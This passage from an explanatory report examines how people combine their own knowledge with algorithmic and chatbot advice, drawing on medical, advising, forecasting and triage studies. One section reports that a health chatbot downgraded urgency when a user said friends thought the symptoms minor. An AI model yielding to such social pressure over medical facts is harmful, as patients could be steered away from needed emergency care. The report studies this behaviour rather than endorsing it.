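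Suppose that half the patients in such a group have a collapsed lung, and that no model can say which half. The best a model can do is to predict 50 per cent for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. A physician who gives a yes-or-no opinion is right about 80 per cent of the patients with a collapsed lung and 80 per cent of those without. Changing the prediction to 80 per cent when she says yes and 20 per cent when she says no lowers the error to 0.16. The paper proves that, apart from a small tolerance for groups that a model can tell apart slightly, the reduction within a group is at least

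$$4\,\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})^2$$

where the covariance measures how closely the physician's opinion and the outcome move together. In the example it is 0.15, so the formula gives 0.09, exactly the improvement from 0.25 to 0.16. If her opinion has no linear relation to the outcome in some group, the covariance is zero there and the method ignores her.

The researchers tried this method on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognize a fully or partly collapsed lung. On average, the physicians were no more accurate than the algorithms, but their judgment improved the predictions for nearly 30 per cent of patients, whom the method could identify beforehand. Their judgment added a good deal even where several models agreed, so agreement between models is a poor reason to stop consulting the doctor. Diagnosis also avoids the main difficulty in the study of bleeding, because a doctor's opinion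 does not change whether a lung has already collapsed.

This method doesn't show whether the improvement comes from private information. Alur and colleagues note that an expert may also, or instead, be applying a better rule to the same image.

### College advisors and their students

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied advisors at Georgia State University who tried to change students' outcomes, which is harder than predicting them. One student told her advisor about a medical condition that kept her from walking long distances and was not in the administrative data. They worked out a schedule with classrooms close together, and she earned high grades that term.

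The advisors took part in a randomized trial of a programme that combined software alerts about students at risk, regular reviews of degree plans, and meetings. After four years, students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher than those with ordinary advising, and after six years more of them had graduated. Of the eleven institutions in the trial, only Georgia State had significant benefits. This suggests that the software was not enough by itself, but the trial cannot separate the advisors' contribution from the software's because it tested the whole programme.

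Schechtman and colleagues looked for that contribution in the advisors' logs, which covered 3,507 meetings with 424 students after incomplete records were removed. For each meeting, advisors had selected what they did from a list of 20 types of intervention. The researchers paired students who had similar records and swapped the interventions between them, as in the emergency study. Five of the 20 types predicted how a student would do in ways that the recorded facts could not explain. These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the data, so the paper estimates that advisors "potentially" used knowledge that an algorithm lacked to target two-thirds of their interventions.

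That estimate is best read as an upper limit, because it includes every use of the five interventions, even if advisors used special knowledge for only some of them. The statistical evidence is also much weaker than in the emergency study, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 after correction for the number of tests. None of the interventions from students' first year was detectably related to results after four years.

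Three of the five interventions were associated with worse grades: correcting a schedule, discussing problems with progress towards a degree, and setting up an appointment. Advisors may have chosen these for students they knew were in trouble, and may have helped those students even though they still did worse than others. But harmful advice would produce the same pattern. One of the two interventions with good results was recommending a schedule, which was associated with returning the next term. But students who plan to return are also the ones who ask about schedules.

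The researchers prove that no amount of such data could show whether advisors target their interventions expertly. They count an intervention as expertly targeted if it helps the student, the advisor chose it because of something outside the algorithm's data, and it helps because of that same fact. The schedule with nearby classrooms meets all three requirements, since it would have done little for a student who could walk easily. The proof constructs two causal models, one with expert targeting and one without, that produce identical records. The researchers therefore also read the advisors' notes and found that advisors considered personal circumstances, money troubles and career goals. The notes make expert targeting more believable, but they contain only what advisors chose to record, and they cannot show what would have happened to the same student under different advice.

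The test also calls for caution because its recorded facts were mostly those available when students enrolled, such as high school grades and family finances. An advisor's reaction to poor grades from the previous term would therefore count as knowledge beyond the algorithm's data, even though an ordinary early-warning system could easily include those grades.

### A photograph the AI never saw

The swap test can show that people know something, but not whether they will use it well when they see an advisor's recommendation. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* proposed in 1993 that people and models have different strengths, so combining their predictions can be better than choosing between them. Hemmer and colleagues tested this directly by controlling who had a particular piece of information.

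Researchers trained an AI model to estimate house prices from the street, city, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and floor area. The dataset also had a photograph of each house, which they withheld from the model. They asked 101 people to estimate the prices of 15 houses. All of them saw the same facts as the AI, and 48 also saw the photographs. For each house, participants gave their own estimate, received the AI's, and adjusted it to reach a final answer. The table shows how far, on average, the estimates were from the listed price.

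| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person has no photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| Person has the photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |

People with the photograph were still much less accurate than the AI when each worked alone. Together they did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. They improved on the AI's result by about 9 per cent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Without the photograph, the combined result was so close to the AI's that the difference could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, the photograph made people's contribution large enough to detect, even though they were less accurate than the AI.

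Participants missed most of the possible benefit. If those with photographs had always picked the better of the two estimates, their average error would have been $101,110, which is $61,970 below the AI's. They captured $27,860 of that, or 45 per cent, by moving towards their own estimate when it was the better one. Participants without photographs captured 34 per cent of a smaller potential gain. But those with photographs also lost $12,789, on balance, through other adjustments, many of them to AI estimates that they should have left alone, so their net gain was $15,071. People in both groups sometimes saw a reason to depart from the AI's estimate when there was none. The photographs increased the number of good corrections but did not noticeably reduce the harm from bad ones.

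In some respects, the experiment made it easier for people's extra knowledge to help. Every house had a photograph, everyone knows roughly what an expensive house looks like, and nobody was in a hurry. The prices were asking prices, which sellers set after seeing the house. Hemmer and colleagues note that in the great majority of studies, people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone.

Their second experiment suggests that people correct an advisor best when its mistakes are easy to see. Participants classified 15 blurred images with help from one of two AI models. Each model was wrong about 27 per cent of the images, but the second tended to be right about the ones people found difficult, so more of its errors were on images they found easy. Participants' final answers were wrong 25 per cent of the time with the first model and 15 per cent with the second. The participants differed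 from the models in capability and had no private information, but an operator with a private fact faces the same problem of recognizing which recommendations to change.

### Where the extra knowledge helps

Sarbin's counsellors and the house-price participants who saw photographs both had information the formula lacked, but only the participants improved on its predictions. One difference is that the counsellors had to predict by themselves, while the participants started from the AI's estimate. Hemmer and colleagues' experiment would also have favoured the AI if it had compared only people working alone with the AI working alone. Much of the clinical research made that comparison, so it is better evidence against replacing a formula with a person than against letting the person correct it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's warning about false exceptions addresses correction directly and is more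 important for an operator.

People probably see fewer false exceptions when they can check the fact involved. A second doctor can ask a patient again about blood thinners, but nobody can confirm in the same way a counsellor's sense that a student lacks ambition or a judge's reading of a defendant's face. None of these studies varied this factor by itself, so its importance is an inference from comparing them. The arithmetic of the 1,000 predictions makes that inference reasonable, because overriding them helped only if the expert was mistaken about fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary cases. An expert can achieve that when checking whether a leg is in plaster, but it is very hard when relying on an impression.

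The person is harder to replace when the fact they know is rare. Designers could give the photographs to the AI, and a model could then learn from thousands of houses how much a neglected garden lowers the price. But a fact that almost never occurs leaves too few past cases to learn from, so the person may be the only one who can take it into account. Rarity also makes it more important to check whether an exception is real, because when real exceptions are very rare, even a small rate of false ones will outnumber them.

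A decisive fact is also easier to use. Someone who knows about the professor's broken leg doesn't need to weigh it against his age and past habits. Blood thinners only raise a patient's risk, so the doctor has to consider them together with the pulse and the blood tests, and studies have long found that people are bad at combining many weak indications. For facts of this kind, Wittman's scale suggests a better division of labour, in which people report what they observe and a formula combines their observations.

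People can learn when they are right to make an exception only if they find out how their decisions turned out. A judge who jails a defendant on a hunch never learns whether that defendant would have come back to court, so the judge can keep trusting such hunches however often they are wrong. College advisors, by contrast, meet the same students again and see their grades. A lack of feedback may explain why experience helped so little in the studies Grove and Meehl collected, since many of the clinicians may rarely have heard what happened to the people they assessed. But the review did not test this explanation, and the advising study did not measure whether advisors improved.

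Hospital drug alerts combine all these difficulties. Prescribing software warns a doctor about an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor can override the warning. She may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years without harm, she may consider the interaction trivial, or she may have stopped reading the warnings after seeing many that shift. Only the first reason involves private information, but all three look the same in a count of overrides. A reviewer who later judges the override from the patient's chart may not be able to tell them apart either, because the chart can lack the same fact as the software. To separate them, a hospital would have to ask the doctor for her reason at the time, check it with the patient, and track what happened afterward, including when doctors accepted the warning.

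## How much should a person trust advice that leaves out what they know, and how much do they?

In an invented example, a café manager uses a program that forecasts lunch sales from the season, the weather and the day of the week. For Thursday it forecasts 100 lunches. The manager knows that the office across the street has a holiday that day, and its staff normally buy 40 of those lunches. If the program makes good use of its data, the best forecast for Thursday is 60. On Friday she has no information that the program lacks, so the best forecast is the program's, even if her own guess is quite different.

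The norm behind both answers is to treat the advice as a summary of the advisor's inputs and adjust it only for what those inputs omit. When the advice is a probability, the operator adjusts it by multiplying the advisor's odds, as in the two-hospital example with the signs of a heart attack. The multiplier should reflect only what her private fact adds to the advisor's data.

Trust based on an advisor's average accuracy doesn't follow this norm. Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases. In five of the 100, the operator knows a decisive fact that the program lacks, and the program is wrong in all five. It is therefore right in 90 of the other 95, or about 95 per cent. An operator who always puts 90 per cent trust in its advice trusts it far too much in the five cases and slightly too little in the rest.

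The loss from trusting a program too little grows when the operator often knows decisive facts that the program lacks. Suppose a program advises on 100 yes-or-no cases. It gets 40 wrong because it lacks facts the operator knows, and it gets 57 of the other 60 right. Its overall accuracy of 57 per cent looks barely better than a coin toss, but its advice is right 95 per cent of the time when the operator has nothing to add.

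The norm assumes that the advisor uses its inputs about as well as anyone could. An operator with good reason to doubt this should correct for that too, for instance if the advisor learned from confounded records like those behind the asthma rule. But feeling that she would have read the same data differently is usually a weak reason, because clinicians have seldom beaten formulas. The operator also needs to know what the inputs are. If the advisor recommends only an action, she has no number to adjust, so the break-even test is also hard to apply.

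### Averaging the advice with one's own estimate

People tend to do something simpler. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people average an algorithm's prediction with their own, using the same weights whether or not they have valuable private information. The paper calls this naive advice weighting.

Suppose the café manager gives equal weight to the program's forecast and her own. Her estimate for Thursday is 50, because she would have guessed 90 for an ordinary Thursday and subtracts 40 for the holiday. Her estimate for Friday is 120.

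| | Thursday (office closed) | Friday (nothing unusual) |
|---|---|---|
| Program's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own estimate | 50 | 120 |
| Average of the two | 75 | 110 |
| Best forecast | 60 | 100 |

On Thursday she stays too close to the program, and on Friday she moves away from a forecast that she should have left alone. To see where the errors come from, write $A$ for the advice, $B$ for the estimate she would make from the program's data alone, $z$ for the adjustment that her private fact calls for, and $w$ for the weight she gives the advice. Her average is then

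$$wA+(1-w)(B+z)=A+(1-w)(B-A)+(1-w)z$$

The best forecast is $A+z$, but she adds only part of $z$. She also adds part of $B-A$, her disagreement with the program about ordinary sales, even though the program predicts those better. On Thursday she subtracts 20 for the holiday instead of 40, and another 5 because she had expected fewer ordinary customers than the program did.

Telling her to trust the program more doesn't solve this, because a higher $w$ reduces the effect of her disagreement about ordinary sales but also discards more of what she knows about the office. A lower $w$ does the opposite. If one day in ten were like Thursday and the rest like Friday, a constant weight of about 0.67 would give the smallest average squared error, but Thursday's forecast would still be 24 too high and Friday's 7 too high.

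When two people estimate the same thing from the same information, their errors often partly cancel, so averaging is a good way to use a colleague's guess. Averaging works badly when one party has a fact that the other lacks, because it reduces the influence of that fact as well as the errors.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. As the researchers had expected, participants followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This bias raised prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

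In another experiment, the researchers showed people which features the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25 per cent, even though nobody explained how the algorithm turned those features into a prediction. This remedy is easy to apply, since a designer can list a model's inputs without being able to interpret the model. It also fits the norm, because a person cannot adjust for what the inputs omit unless she knows what they include.

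The third experiment went further, with an intervention meant to stop people from weighting the advice at all. It steered them towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which is close to teaching them the norm directly. The intervention reduced prediction error by 34 per cent.

So people can get better at this, at least in a forecasting task, but it is less clear how well the remedies would work elsewhere. The effect of a holiday on lunch sales is easy to express as a number, but a doctor who thinks a patient looks grey has no obvious number to add. A list of inputs also helps only with facts the person is already thinking about, as the pilots' errors over Hanover showed.

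### Counting the same evidence twice

The operator and the advisor often share some information, which the operator can mistakenly count twice. Suppose a doctor and a program both base their estimates on the same patient's chart. One in ten patients of this kind has a certain disease, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the findings in the chart multiply the odds by 4, giving 4 to 9, or a 31 per cent chance. The doctor arrives at 31 per cent, then sees that the program gives the same figure. If she treats the program's figure as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 9, or 64 per cent. But the program's figure comes from findings she has already counted, so the chance is still 31 per cent.

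Double counting can also make a doctor underestimate the risk of disease. If the findings divide the odds by 4 instead, the chance of disease falls from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent. Counting the findings twice lowers it to 0.7 per cent, which might be low enough for her to cancel a test.

Private information can hide the mistake. Suppose the doctor also notices a sign at the bedside that doubles the odds. The correct chance is 47 per cent, but if she counts the chart twice she gets 78 per cent. She may feel that the sign was decisive, although most of the excess came from the chart.

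How much a second source adds therefore depends on where each source got its evidence. In the earlier example of a rare disease, a second alarm raised the chance of illness from 6.5 to 83.1 per cent, but only because the two alarms were independent. If both alarms responded to the same ambiguous test result and always went off together, the second would add no information.

Amin and colleagues build a theory around this error, which economists call correlation neglect. They split the benefit of advice into two parts. The marginal value of the AI's information is how much the advice would improve the results of an ideal reasoner who already knew what the person knows. The behavioral penalty is how much the person loses by combining the advice badly with their own knowledge. Advice makes decisions worse whenever the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

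In the chart example, the marginal value is zero because the doctor had already read everything the program read. To calculate the penalty, suppose that treating a healthy patient does as much harm as leaving an ill one untreated, so the doctor treats when she thinks the chance of disease is above 50 per cent. About 31 of every 100 patients with this chart are ill. Without the program, she treats none of the 100 and makes 31 errors. With it, she thinks the chance is 64 per cent, treats all 100 and makes 69 errors. The penalty is 38 extra errors, even though every figure from the program was accurate.

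The key quantity in the theory is overlap, the share of the advisor's information that adds nothing to what the person knows. The next table shows the best arrangement for someone who treats the advice as independent of her own information.

| Overlap | Best arrangement as the advisor improves |
|---|---|
| Low | Person with advice, then advisor alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone, then person with advice, then advisor alone |
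| High | Person alone, then advisor alone |

With intermediate overlap, a weak advisor adds too little to make up for the double counting, so the person does better without it. With high overlap, she should not have the advice at any stage.

Overlap stays roughly constant as an advisor gets better at using a fixed pool of sources. A stronger program that reads the same charts would have about the same overlap with the doctor. To lower the overlap, a designer would have to give the program something the doctor hasn't seen, such as the patient's genome or records from another hospital.

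In every row, once the advisor is good enough, the best arrangement is to let it decide alone. This result assumes that people keep making the same mistake as the advisor improves, and Amin and colleagues stress that automation would become the best choice later if people learned to use advice well. The result also concerns average losses in a model built from many small cues, so it may not hold for rare cases decided by a single fact.

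### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the effects of private and shared information together. They gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and asked how likely various conditions were and whether to treat or follow up. They varied at random whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI model's predictions, both or neither.

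The model had learned from about 224,000 chest X-rays and used nothing else. The X-ray was therefore shared information, while the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) was private information that the model lacked. The history can change what an image means. For example, a cloudy patch might be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely, but without a cough, blood and therefore cancer become more likely.

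No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. Participants' stated probabilities differed from this standard by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Clinical history reduced the distance by 4.0 per cent, a statistically significant but small improvement of about 0.01 on that scale. This may somewhat overstate the benefit of the history, because the five experts had read it too. A participant who gave weight to the same notes could agree with the experts more often without being right more often.

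The AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' performance on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' own 18.3 per cent closer to the AI's, but the good and bad effects cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and worsened the performance of those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. Having the history did not detectably change how much the predictions helped.

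To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues used the part of the experiment in which the same radiologist read the same X-ray with and without the AI. Some radiologists came back to each patient after at least two weeks, and others read all their cases first without the AI and then with it. The researchers fitted an equation of this form:

$$\log(\text{odds with AI})=b\cdot\log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence})+d\cdot\log(\text{own odds})$$

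Here the strength of the evidence is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. For an ideal reasoner, $b$ and $d$ are both 1, and the strength takes into account what she has already seen in the X-ray. The best-fitting version had $b$ = 0.26 and $d$ = 0.88, and it calculated the strength as if the radiologist's reading and the AI's were independent. The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight and counted the X-ray twice.

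The two can coexist. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, a radiologist's own reading gives this patient a 50 per cent chance, and the AI predicts 30 per cent. Taken alone, the AI's prediction is evidence for the condition, because it is higher than 10 per cent, and it multiplies the odds by about 3.9. If the radiologist treated it as independent evidence and gave it full weight, she would raise her estimate to 79 per cent. With a weight of 0.26, she raises it to about 59 per cent. But her reading and the AI's prediction come from the same X-ray, and the AI's prediction is lower, so she should probably have lowered her estimate.

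Similarly, in the data, when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who didn't, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered theirs. The researchers also sorted the readings by how someone who treats the AI as independent evidence would change their estimate, compared with an ideal reasoner.

| Such a person would move | Share of readings | Actual change in distance from the experts when the AI was available |
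|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| In the right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

A negative number means that the AI helped. Weighted by their shares, the three effects nearly cancel, which explains why the average is close to zero. If underweighting had been the only mistake, the AI's predictions could still have helped, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. The pattern supports the double-counting explanation, although the researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

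The radiologists were told in their instructions that the AI used only the X-ray. They also studied 50 examples of its output and had to answer comprehension questions before they could start. Their results are in some tension with the forecasting experiment, in which showing people the algorithm's features reduced errors. They don't contradict it, because every radiologist had the explanation and nobody can tell how much worse they would have done without it. But forecasters who know the algorithm's inputs can check which of their facts it lacks. A radiologist has to judge how much of her impression of an image comes from features that the AI also picked up, and she may have no way to find out.

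Agarwal and colleagues estimate that an ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the participants. But unless radiologists get better at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgement, the researchers recommend sending most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Under their rule, the AI's prediction determines where each case goes. That works well for typical patients, because when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. But the rule would also send a patient to the AI alone if the X-ray looked clear but the patient's notes contained the decisive fact.

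### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases

A person can follow advice too often, or follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues developed a way to measure these two faults separately, because they may need different remedies. Someone who misjudges an advisor's overall accuracy may only need to see its track record, while someone who can't tell which recommendations to follow may need a better display or a reason to think harder about each case.

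They define a person's reliance level as the share of cases in which she follows the advice, counting only cases in which it differs from what she would have decided alone. (When the two agree, nobody can tell whether she is relying on it.) They then compare four scores. $R_0$ is the result of the better simple policy, either always following the advice or never following it. $R$ is the best result possible when she chooses case by case. $R_m$ is the best result possible at her actual reliance level, and $B$ is what she achieves. The losses are

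$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0}\qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}$$

Suppose a doctor disagrees with a program about 100 yes-or-no decisions. She has a decisive private fact in 20 of them, and she is right every time. The program is right in 60 of the other 80, and she is right in 20. Always following the program gives 60 correct decisions, and never following it gives 40, so $R_0$ is 60. The best policy is to follow it except when she has the private fact, which gives 80. The table compares four doctors in this position.

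| Doctor | Follows the program | Correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it except when she has the private fact | 80 times | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 100 times | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Also keeps her own answer in 20 ordinary cases | 60 times | 70 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Follows it in 80 cases picked at random | 80 times | 56 | 0 | 1.2 |

The last doctor's reliance level is exactly right, but she still does worse than the program alone. Getting her to trust it more or less would not address the problem. Naive advice weighting has a similar fault, since a constant weight may be suitable on average but wrong on almost every day.

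A reviewer who counted errors in the usual way would conclude that this doctor relies on the program too much, because she accepts 32 wrong recommendations and rejects only 12 right ones. But she also scores below the program, which suggests that she should follow it more. Guo and colleagues point out that published studies contain the same contradiction. When they reanalyzed three well-known experiments, they found sources of loss missing from the original interpretations.

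Measuring loss by results also means that an error in how much the doctor relies on the program counts only as much as it worsens the results. If she and the program were equally good at some kind of case, how much she relied on it there wouldn't matter.

However, private information causes problems for this method. The calculation of $R$ uses the recorded facts of each case, the advice, and the answer the person would have given alone. Suppose the records don't show when the doctor had her private fact, and nothing else in them hints at it. An ideal reasoner with those records would see only that the program is right in 60 of 100 disagreements and would always follow it. The best possible score would then appear to be 60, the same as $R_0$, so calculating $R$ would mean dividing by zero. A doctor who got 80 decisions right would also score above the supposed maximum. To measure her trust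 properly, the hospital would have to record what she knew, or at least how sure she was, before she saw the advice.

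## Why do people's facts so often fail to reach a conversational AI system?

The call script in David Mason's case had no place for Addison's disease, and the pilots' diversion aid could not take in news about traffic at Hanover. People can type any fact into a chatbot in ordinary words, but they often don't know which facts matter, and the chatbot may not ask about them. Even when someone mentions the decisive fact, the chatbot may misread it or lose track of it.

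### The Oxford trial

The main evidence is a randomized trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Participants imagined they were the patient and had to name the conditions they considered relevant and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others, who didn't know those answers, had listed the conditions worth considering.

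The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups talked to a large language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), the kind of system behind a chatbot. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same two questions directly.

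| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using a source of their choice | 47% | about 43% |

(The control group's figures are from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a news report on the trial.)

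People who used a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, who looked things up for themselves and had 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95 per cent interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ detectably in choosing a level of care, and all of them tended to underestimate the urgency. The models alone chose the right level 56.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice among the five levels, so complete information would not have been enough to get every patient to the right place.

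Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at identifying conditions and no better at choosing care.

### Two places where information was lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, and the results show roughly where the loss occurred. Given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. In conversation with a participant, they did so in about 69 per cent of cases on average (65.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 67.0 per cent for Llama 3 and 73.2 per cent for Command R+). Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answers at most 34.5 per cent of the time.

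So about 26 percentage points were lost between the scenario and the chatbot's replies, and at least another 34 between the replies and the participant's answer. The first loss fits the idea that people's facts did not reach the model. The second, larger loss occurred because people didn't use the useful information the model had given them. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. Much of the gap would have remained even if people had told the chatbot everything.

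Missing facts may not be the only cause of the first loss. The researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, whereas a participant might have asked only whether to see a doctor, or a closed question such as "Could this be related to stress?" A model that answers only the question asked may not mention the condition, even if it has all the facts.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In the other nine, which make up 30 per cent of all the conversations read, the participant apparently never gave the missing information. This is close to the 26-point loss, but with so few conversations the match could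 be a coincidence.

One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. The participant had these details in writing and did not have to notice or remember them, but lacked the medical knowledge to see that they mattered. A doctor would normally make up for this by asking. Each scenario also included details irrelevant to the illness, as a real patient's life does, so participants had to choose what to report without knowing the diagnosis, which they needed to judge what was relevant.

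Another participant appears to have held back information on purpose and used it later to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. This is reasonable when someone doesn't know how far to trust a source, and doctors sometimes do the same with a second opinion. But it leaves the chatbot with less information, which can make a good advisor look bad.

A small difference in what people reported could accompany a very large difference in the advice. Two participants with the brain haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that participant to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an inconsistency in the model, but the sudden onset may explain some of the difference, since it is a classic sign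 of this kind of bleed. Even without that detail, the advice to lie down was poor, because the symptoms both participants reported can also indicate meningitis.

### Facts that arrive and still get lost

Some information reached the models but did not help. In two of the 30 conversations, the model gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). A person who tries to be thorough can therefore add details that the model weighs more heavily than the decisive fact.

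Ambiguous wording is another cause. In a test from *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026), a 60-year-old man with upper abdominal pain writes "im foing to drink and sleep". The researchers meant alcohol, but one OpenAI model took "drink" to mean water and replied that small sips were a good idea.

There is less evidence on whether models forget facts from early in a long conversation. *MedMT-Bench* (2026) tests models' memory and understanding over many turns of medical dialogue. It includes 17 models, but the strongest, such as GPT-5, date from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to the systems people use now. The Oxford conversations are older still, and most of the problems in them did not depend on their length.

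### Why simulated patients gave the wrong answer

Testing chatbots on more than a thousand people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues checked whether simulated patients would have predicted their results. They gave GPT-4o the scenarios, instructed it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations. They based the instructions on those in CRAFT-MD, a framework that Johri and colleagues published in 2025 for testing models in conversation instead of on exam questions.

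The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3 per cent. They were also far more uniform, and for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

The simulation was little help even in showing which scenarios are hardest, which it could have done if it had been too optimistic by a constant amount. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on level of care in one scenario than in another, real participants scored only about two to three points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores had no relationship.

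Bean and colleagues do not establish why the simulated patients did so well. One likely reason is that a language model given a case description tends to report its details in order, while people leave out details that are embarrassing or don't seem worth typing. If so, the simulation omitted the behaviour the researchers needed to study. Exam questions had a similar weakness. The models usually passed when tested on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent while people using it scored below 20 per cent.

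The human participants were also only role-playing. They weren't in pain or afraid, and they received £2.25 each, so some may have put in less effort than a sick person would. But a sick person doesn't have a written summary of the symptoms to copy from. Real patients could therefore be better or worse than the participants at informing a chatbot.

### Whether newer models ask

Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024, and these models are now old. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. One of the Oxford researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. A similar randomized trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*,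 compares people using a language model with people using an internet search. The trial registry lists it as completed.

The low scores of 2024 may not carry over to current models. A more capable model may ask better questions, infer more from an incomplete message and explain its conclusion more clearly. But more medical knowledge would help little by itself, because the 2024 models could already name a relevant condition in nearly all cases.

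Several tests of newer systems have measured triage, the choice of how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The study used 60 cases written by clinicians and varied the circumstances to obtain 960 responses. The tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 per cent of the emergencies, including some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. When the message said that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, the recommendation for borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, even though the remark added no medical fact.

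A reply to this study, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), objects to the researchers' prompt. It told the tool to use only the information in the message and to choose an answer even if it would normally ask clarifying questions first, so the tool could not show whether it had good judgment about when to ask. This is a fair criticism of using the 52 per cent to forecast what happens to real users, but it is less convincing as an excuse for a wrong answer when the message already contained the decisive facts.

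Other tests also remove the need to ask for facts. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each chatbot received a single message that had to include every clinical fact needed for the right decision. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used preset respiratory scenarios and found that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7 per cent of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3 per cent and Grok 4.1 in 13.3 per cent. For high-risk scenarios, the figures were 8, 16 and 22 per cent. These tests mostly measure a chatbot's capability once it has the information. A model that does well on them could still fail a patient who doesn't mention a fact that the test message would have included.

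Hua and colleagues tried to measure the missing information. On 28 July 2026, they tested three models that approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on four cases, each opening with a short, misspelled complaint. In one, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". It comes out only later that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely, which together suggest ketoacidosis. In another, a patient with a "pulled" leg muscle turns out to have a swollen calf after a long ride and to take hormonal contraception, so the cause may be a blood clot.

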